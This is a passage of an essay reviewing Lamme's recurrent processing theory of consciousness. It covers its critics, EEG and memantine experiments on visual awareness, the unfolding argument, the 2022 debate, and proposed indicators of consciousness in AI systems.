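The neuroscientist Morten Overgaard argued that neural evidence depends on introspection and so cannot replace it. Researchers are interested in recurrence only because it accompanies what people say they see. If those reports are unreliable, the link between recurrence and experience is unreliable too.

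Lamme replied that introspection is useful but limited. As in 2006, he could trust it in the clear cases and doubt it in the disputed ones. This answers the charge of circularity, since people treated the feeling of hot and cold in a similar way. They first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what they felt, and later used the readings to correct those feelings. But Lamme's reply does not justify the step from clear cases to Stage 3. Block explained the difficulty by comparing consciousness with water. Chemists can infer what distant water is like from the water they have studied, because no one thinks that our access to water is part of what water is. Few people are as sure that access is not part of consciousness.

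Anil Seth and Adam Barrett, of the University of Sussex, objected that recurrent processing persists in unconscious states. If it does, recurrence alone cannot be consciousness. Lamme's best evidence against this objection was that anaesthetised monkeys lose the figure-ground signal, but that shows only that one kind of recurrent signal can disappear with consciousness. He could also reply that the remaining loops are too weak, since his 2006 definition required interactions "of sufficient strength". Unless the threshold is fixed in advance, though, he could use that reply to dismiss almost any contrary result.

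Block's distinction between core and total correlates allows a better reply to the objection. Recurrence in visual areas might determine what a person sees, provided that the rest of the brain is in a suitable state. Block suggested that this background involves connections between the cortex, the thalamus and the upper brainstem, and noted that different general anaesthetics all seem to disable connections to the thalamus. The amended theory can meet the objection, but local recurrence is then no longer sufficient for experience on its own, and researchers have to find out what the background includes. Global workspace theorists will say that it includes the frontoparietal network.

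Naotsugu Tsuchiya and Jeroen van Boxtel rejected Lamme's definition, arguing that recurrence is neither necessary nor sufficient for consciousness. Lamme's case was stronger on necessity, where experiments with masks and magnetic pulses support him, although most of them concern very brief images and artificial flashes, and the results may not generalise to every kind of experience. On sufficiency he could reply, as before, that people who report nothing may still have experienced something. That reply answers any counterexample in which the only sign of unconsciousness is a missing report, but not masking or blindsight, because Lamme himself accepted that people in those conditions do not experience the stimulus. If researchers found strong local recurrence in either condition, he would have to give up his definition or accept that these people do experience the stimulus.

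### Is experience without function open to science?

Cohen and Dennett objected more generally to theories that separate experience from all cognitive functions, and they counted Lamme's among them. They argued that no experiment could confirm or refute any of these theories. Scientists learn about experience from words, button presses and other products of cognitive functions. If an experience has no effect on those functions, nothing can count as evidence that it occurs.

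Cohen and Dennett's main argument was a thought experiment they called the "perfect experiment". Surgeons isolate the areas of a patient's visual cortex that represent colour. These areas still work as before, with whatever recurrence Lamme thinks consciousness requires, but they can no longer send signals to higher areas. The rest of the visual system is intact. When shown a red apple, the patient recognises it as an apple but says it has no colour. If that shade of red used to excite the patient, it no longer does, because the surgery has also cut the colour areas off from emotional reactions, which Cohen and Dennett count as functions.

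Cohen and Dennett thought that Lamme would have to say that the patient experiences red but cannot access the experience. They asked what could count against the theory if even this patient's denial does not. They also considered whether the colour area might have an experience of its own, as some people say of the right hemisphere in split-brain patients. Connecting the area to a loudspeaker would produce no reports of colour, because the area has no means of choosing what to say. Connecting it to a system that could select thoughts and describe them might produce such reports, but they thought this would be because the colour information had then become conscious.

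They required information to be available to functions such as attention, memory and the control of action, but they did not require actual behaviour. On their view, a completely paralysed person can be conscious if the person can still attend to sounds and remember them, and could act on them if the paralysis lifted. They said a scientific theory should specify which functions are needed and how those functions work together.

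Johannes Fahrenfort and Lamme answered in *A true science of consciousness explains phenomenology* (2012). They argued that a science of consciousness has to explain experience itself, so a theory that explains only how people access and report information is incomplete. This is a fair objection to anyone who assumes from the start that consciousness is access. But it gives experimenters no way to detect an experience that the subject denies, which is what Cohen and Dennett had asked for.

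The details of the theory offer better replies. The perfect experiment concerns a brain area cut off from everything, whereas the contents of Stage 3 are still connected to the rest of the brain. A cue can bring them into working memory, and Lamme thought that they could produce learning. If being slightly excited by a colour counts as functional access to it, as Cohen and Dennett said, then these effects should count too, and Stage 3 is not experience without function. Separating experience from access also does not require accepting the strange result of the surgery. Block separated the two but did not think that an isolated piece of cortex could have experiences.

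Lamme's theory also makes some claims that could be proved false. If people clearly saw a stimulus without recurrence, recurrence would not be necessary for seeing. Cohen and Dennett suggested that more of the theory was untestable than is the case. Only the claim that local recurrence is enough for experience when no report is available cannot be tested. The opposite claim, that Stage 3 involves no experience, has the same weakness, because people would also give no report if they had an experience they could not access. Cohen and Dennett could answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever proposes an extra kind of consciousness. The term "preconscious" already covered the same brain activity, and they wanted to know what calling it conscious added.

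Cohen and Dennett (2012), in *Response to Fahrenfort and Lamme*, presented the dispute as an imagined conversation. The two scientists tell a patient that he is conscious of red, because they have detected recurrence in his colour areas, but he insists that everything looks grey. When a person and an instrument disagree, we normally ask how reliable the instrument has been elsewhere and whether anything could explain the person's mistake. An obvious explanation here is that surgeons have cut the route by which the patient could learn about the colour. But if access is part of experience, cutting that route would also have removed the experience, and he would say the same thing.

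## Experimental tests and later uses, 2010 to 2026

Before researchers could use a brain measurement to overrule the report of Cohen and Dennett's imagined patient, they would have to show that it reliably tracks experience in people whose reports nobody doubts. They mostly have to measure healthy people's brain activity from outside the skull, and one signal they can detect this way seems to fit Lamme's theory well.

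### A brain wave that accompanies seeing

Experimenters show participants a stimulus that they notice on only some trials, then compare the average EEG from seen and unseen trials. About 200 ms after the stimulus appears, the voltage over the back of the head is more negative on seen trials. The Finnish psychologists Mika Koivisto and Antti Revonsuo call this difference the visual awareness negativity. In a 2010 review, they concluded that it accompanied awareness more consistently than either a change at about 100 ms or a positive wave at about 400 ms. The negativity's timing and location are roughly what one would expect from feedback within the visual areas.

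In *Visual awareness negativity is an early neural correlate of awareness*, Eklund and Wiens (2018) looked for the negativity in a preregistered experiment. They showed people faint striped patches in different quarters of the visual field, adjusted to each person's threshold of awareness. They compared seen and unseen trials only when people had correctly said where the patch was, so the two kinds of trial did not differ in accuracy. They found very strong evidence for the negativity with both large and small patches.

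Lamme also needs the signal to be independent of attention, and the results on that are mixed. *Attentional Modulation of Change Detection ERP Components by Peripheral Retro-Cueing* summarises masking experiments in which Koivisto's group varied whether a stimulus was a target or something to ignore. Whether it was a target affected the negativity between 200 and 260 ms but not between 130 and 200 ms, and ignored stimuli still produced a strong negativity. Koivisto and Revonsuo's review nevertheless concluded that the negativity seems to depend on spatial attention, which is attention to the place where the stimulus appears. But *The Effects of Spatial Attention Focus and Visual Awareness*, a 2022 experiment with pictures of faces, found that visible faces produced the negativity even in unattended places, although it was larger in attended ones. People rarely ignore a place completely, so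 a little spatial attention may still be necessary.

Attending to a stimulus also makes the voltage more negative, at the same electrodes and at about the same time. According to *Perceptual Awareness Negativity* (2021), the two effects differ only in that experimenters measure the awareness effect by comparing seen with unseen stimuli, and the attention effect by comparing relevant with irrelevant ones. The visual awareness negativity may therefore be partly or wholly an effect of attention.

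### What people miss when attention is elsewhere

In a 2012 experiment, Pitts, Martinez and Hillyard recorded EEG during inattentional blindness. People did a demanding task while line segments in the background sometimes formed a square. After 240 squares, the experimenters asked about them, and more than half of the participants had not noticed any. The squares changed the voltage at the back of the head between 220 and 260 ms, whether or not people were aware of them. A second difference, between 300 and 340 ms, appeared only when people were aware of the squares.

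The first result agrees with what Scholte's group found in 2006, but the second makes it harder to interpret. In a 2014 follow-up, *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception*, Pitts and colleagues found the visual awareness negativity only in people who were aware of the shapes. It averaged −1.58 microvolts when the shapes did not matter for the task and −3.19 microvolts when they did.

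Lamme's supporters cannot treat both signals as equivalent evidence of local recurrence. If the negativity marks local recurrence, people who missed the squares did not have it, and inattentional blindness is not an example of Stage 3. If the earlier signal marks it, inattentional blindness does involve local recurrence, but the brain wave that best tracks awareness comes afterwards, so a critic can say that experience begins with the later wave.

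Both experiments classified people by asking whether they had noticed anything. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues tested how reliable such answers are in five online experiments with more than 25,000 participants (*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, 2025). In the first, people judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial an unexpected red line appeared to one side. Afterwards, 28.6 per cent said they had noticed nothing unusual. Participants were then told about the line and asked which side it had been on. Of those who had said they noticed nothing, 63.6 per cent chose correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In a larger version, even the 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance.

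The experimenters also measured how cautious people were, by asking some participants the same question when there had been no extra object. In the fifth experiment, a coloured shape crossed the screen for five seconds. About 71 per cent of people who had the shape on their screen said they noticed something, as did about 7 per cent of people who had no shape. Signal detection theory uses these two rates, the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F, to separate sensitivity (d′) from bias (c):

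d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations. A d′ of zero means people cannot tell the two situations apart, and a positive c means they lean towards saying "no". Here d′ was 2.01 and c was 0.45. With the same sensitivity and no bias, about 84 per cent of the people shown the shape would have said they noticed it.

This supports Lamme's suspicion that some people who deny seeing something did see it, but it supports his account of Stage 3 much less. The participants had some access to the information, since they could use it to answer a question, but the information was meagre. Among people who denied noticing the shape in the fifth experiment, d′ was 0.12 for its colour and 0.23 for its form, and they could not say which side it was on. Nartker and colleagues suggest that inattention may degrade awareness without abolishing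 it, which is a more modest claim than Lamme's. Lamme also counts correct guesses in blindsight as unconscious behaviour, so he would need a reason to treat correct guesses differently here. Each person could be surprised only once, so the experimenters pooled everyone's answers as if they came from one observer. The pooled result cannot show whether most people saw a little or a few saw the object well.

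### Masking compared with inattention

In Lamme's four-stage model, local recurrence survives inattention but not masking. Experimenters have tested this with the Kanizsa triangle, an illusion in which the brain combines three black discs with wedges cut out of them to produce a bright triangle that seems to lie on top. In *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, Lamme cites a 2017 experiment by Fahrenfort and colleagues in which masking disrupted brain signals specific to the illusion, but inattention during the attentional blink did not.

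*Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms* (2025) made the comparison fairer by making masking and the attentional blink impair performance equally. Signals that probably reflect the feedforward sweep did not differ between the two conditions. From 140 to 250 ms, however, the EEG carried more information about the illusion, and about whether separate lines were aligned, during the attentional blink than during masking. This is good evidence that Stage 3 exists as a distinct state of the visual cortex. It does not favour Lamme over Dehaene, because Dehaene's group had also said that preconscious stimuli set up local loops.

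A 2026 experiment is harder to reconcile with Lamme's theory. In *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word*, a cue after a masked word could bring the word to consciousness, although its sensory trace had gone. If the mask had already stopped recurrence in the early visual areas, that recurrence cannot have produced the experience. The article discusses a possibility that might reconcile the result with the theory, which is that the cue starts new local recurrence in higher areas of the temporal lobe. But the brain already represents the word's identity and meaning unconsciously without the cue, so it is unclear what the extra recurrence would add.

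Matthias Michel and Adrien Doerig had used other late effects against local theories in *A new empirical challenge for local theories of consciousness* (2022). In one display, a line flashes in the centre and further lines appear on either side of it, moving outwards. The upper half of the central line is slightly offset from the lower half, and people see this offset in the moving lines. If a later line has the opposite offset, the two cancel out and people cannot report either one, even when the lines are hundreds of milliseconds apart. The visual system must have kept the first offset that long to combine it with the second, yet people do not seem to experience it separately. Lamme usually explains missing reports as inattention or forgetting, which is less convincing here because people are watching the lines and trying to report the offset.

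Defenders of local recurrence, including the philosopher Benjamin Kozuch, can answer that storing a feature is not the same as processing it recurrently. The brain might store the first offset unconsciously until it has combined the two offsets, and only then begin the recurrent processing that produces an experience. Recordings could test this answer, because if it is right, recurrence specific to the offset must start late. The timing of the V1 figure signal would then also be a poor guide to when experience begins in displays of this kind.

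### Drugs that block NMDA receptors

In 2006 Lamme hoped to study consciousness at the level of molecules, which depended on finding a receptor that recurrent signals need and feedforward signals do not. A 2012 experiment in monkeys by Matthew Self and colleagues came close to finding one. According to *A causal role of the NMDA receptor in recurrent processing* (Noorman, Stein and colleagues, 2025), blocking NMDA receptors in V1 weakened the late figure-ground signal, while blocking AMPA receptors, another type, weakened the first response instead. Two NMDA blockers had opposite effects on the overall level of activity, but both impaired the figure-ground signal.

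The NMDA blocker ketamine makes it harder for people to tell textures apart, but it also sedates them and affects other receptors. Noorman and colleagues in Amsterdam therefore used memantine, a milder NMDA blocker. In two experiments, with 29 and 27 participants, each person took 20 mg of memantine on one day and a placebo on another, without them or the experimenters knowing which was which. The experimenters trained a computer to detect three properties of a Kanizsa figure from the EEG. Local contrast, their marker of feedforward processing, was easiest to detect at 86 ms. Detection of line alignment, which depends largely on horizontal connections, peaked at 242 ms in the first experiment, and detection of the illusory triangle, which depends on feedback, peaked at 273 ms.

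Memantine made the triangle easier to detect in both experiments, although the experimenters had expected it to make detection harder. It had no clear effect on detection of local contrast. The improvement was significant only when people attended to the triangle and there was no mask, but the statistics do not establish that the improvement depends on attention. The experimenters speculate that the drug made brain activity less variable, perhaps through other receptors.

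Memantine therefore seems to affect feedback more than the feedforward sweep, as the monkey results would suggest, but the direction of the effect is unexplained. The drug also didn't change how well people saw the triangle. Perhaps the effect was too small to show up in behaviour, or the task was too easy or too hard to reveal it. Until a drug changes recurrence and experience together, these experiments are better evidence about how recurrence works than about whether it is conscious.

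### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2018), in *The Unfolding Argument*, raised an objection that no brain recording could answer. Take a simple recurrent network whose activity at each step depends on its current input and on its own previous activity:

hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ)

Here xₜ is the input at step t, hₜ is the network's activity, W is its recurrent connections and U is its input connections. To run the network for ten steps without feedback, an engineer can build ten copies of it and use W to connect each copy to the next. The first copy computes h₁, the second uses h₁ to compute h₂, and so on. Signals travel only forward in the new network, which produces exactly the same output but needs ten times as many units.

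If the original network can output the report "I see a red square", so can the unfolded one. If the unfolded network is conscious, then recurrence is not necessary for consciousness, and if it is not conscious, no behavioural test could reveal the difference. Doerig and colleagues concluded that such theories are either false or outside science, because they held that researchers have to start from reports and other behaviour.

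That last step conflicts with Lamme's 2006 proposal, under which the unfolded network has no experience because it has no recurrence. But the clear cases that justify relying on recurrence were all brains. Researchers can interrupt recurrence in a brain and test whether the person stops seeing, so the theory remains testable there. The unfolding argument is stronger against applying the theory to systems with a very different structure, where recurrence has not been shown to be a reliable sign of experience.

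### What Lamme changed

Seth and Barrett had objected in 2010 that recurrence persists in unconscious states. Lamme took up this problem, which he called the missing ingredient, in *Challenges for theories of consciousness* (2018). Something must distinguish the recurrence that produces experience from other recurrence, because neurons in the spinal cord also exchange signals and almost nobody thinks the spinal cord sees anything.

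In his 2020 article, Lamme proposed that the important function is perceptual organisation, which includes grouping features into objects and separating figures from their background. He argued that masking removes perceptual organisation but inattention does not. Feature detection and category recognition continue under masking and even anaesthesia, so they cannot be what makes vision conscious. This claim is more specific than "recurrence of sufficient strength". But anyone who thinks that people in inattentional blindness are not conscious of what they miss will conclude from the same results that perceptual organisation can be unconscious.

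The boundary is also less clear than the proposal suggests. Lamme acknowledged that the Kanizsa illusion occurs with stimuli people cannot see in some experiments but not in others. The evidence is also mixed on whether the brain can unconsciously correct colours for the lighting, a question that was the weak point of his 2006 prediction about learning.

Lamme originally held that conscious experience required feedback to return all the way to V1, but by 2022 he had dropped this requirement. The change makes the theory easier to reconcile with experiences that do not involve V1, but much of his early evidence came from V1.

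### The 2022 debate

Lamme explained that change at a public debate in Amsterdam in 2022, at the annual meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness. Mudrik, Boly and colleagues (2025) published the positions and a summary of the discussion in *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*. Recurrent processing theory was one of the four theories debated, and the article cites Lamme's 2006 paper and his 2000 article with Roelfsema as sources for the theory. The review *Consciousness in the Brain* (2026) calls it an influential version of the view that sensory areas are enough for consciousness. Another review, *Conscious birds* (2025), uses it to ask what connections and activity a bird's brain would need to be conscious.

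Lamme argued that his theory explains aspects of vision that its rivals leave out. For example, we see a face as a single thing with a colour, a shape and a position, and we still see an illusion when we know it is one. Local recurrence combines features such as colour and shape, and Lamme saw nothing in frontal activity that would explain how they are combined. Dehaene replied that a theory of consciousness has to explain why some of the brain's organisation of a scene is conscious, but need not explain how the brain organises the scene.

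Dehaene also cited a 2018 experiment from Roelfsema's laboratory in which monkeys looked for a dot so faint that they sometimes missed it. Visual areas responded strongly whether or not the monkeys reported the dot, while neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, responded sharply only when the monkeys reported it. Dehaene took this to suggest that visual areas cannot be the basis of conscious perception. Lamme can make the same reply as he did about the catch trials, and a strong response is also not necessarily a recurrent one.

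The speakers disagreed even about what happens in inattentional blindness. Lamme said that people consciously see the unattended object. Boly, speaking for integrated information theory, said that they may see some of its simple features, while Dehaene and Stephen Fleming said that they do not see it. Lamme compared his position to quantum physics, where researchers accepted strange conclusions because the evidence required them. Fleming answered that a strange conclusion about experience may mean that a theory no longer addresses what it was supposed to explain. Lamme had complained in 2006 that using behaviour to draw the line between conscious and unconscious processing was a matter of taste, and he now said much the same about the whole debate.

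Lamme has said what findings would change his mind. One would be recurrence in someone who is not conscious of the stimulus, once researchers have ruled out problems with attention, memory or report. Another would be conscious experience without recurrence, which researchers might look for by blocking feedback connections with drugs or light-sensitive proteins. Evidence that the late signals in visual cortex come from slow feedforward pathways would also undermine the theory. The first condition is a weaker test than it appears, because Lamme attributes the disputed cases to inattention.

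Mudrik and colleagues asked how many neurons and areas a loop must include, whether an exchange between V1 and neighbouring V2 would be enough, and how separate loops for sight and hearing could yield one experience. They also reported that, in a database of 503 consciousness experiments, 97 per cent of those on the theory concern what people are conscious of, and hardly any concern whether someone is conscious at all. Little research therefore directly addresses Lamme's 2006 suggestion of using recurrence to assess patients in a coma.

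### Indicators for AI systems

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues listed properties that would count as evidence of consciousness in an AI system according to several scientific theories. They took two of these properties from recurrent processing theory, and *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) reproduces both. The first is that the parts of the system that handle input use "algorithmic recurrence". The second is that these parts produce "organised, integrated perceptual representations", which is close to the function Lamme emphasised in 2020. The updated version, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), uses such indicators to adjust the estimated probability that a system is conscious, without treating any of them as proof.

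How recurrence is defined makes a large difference for language models. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) treats the lack of recurrence in most language models as an objection to their being conscious, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) says that on Lamme's theory a purely feedforward system stays unconscious however intelligent it becomes. But a language model feeds each word it produces back in as input, which could be counted as a loop. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) includes a "pure" version of the theory on which any structured feedback might be enough, whatever the system is processing. In his summary in the 2025 debate article, Lamme describes his position as functionalism and says that the relevant functions "happen to be mediated by recurrent interactions in most brains". Taken at face value, this would allow a machine to be conscious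 if it performed those functions, perhaps even without recurrence.
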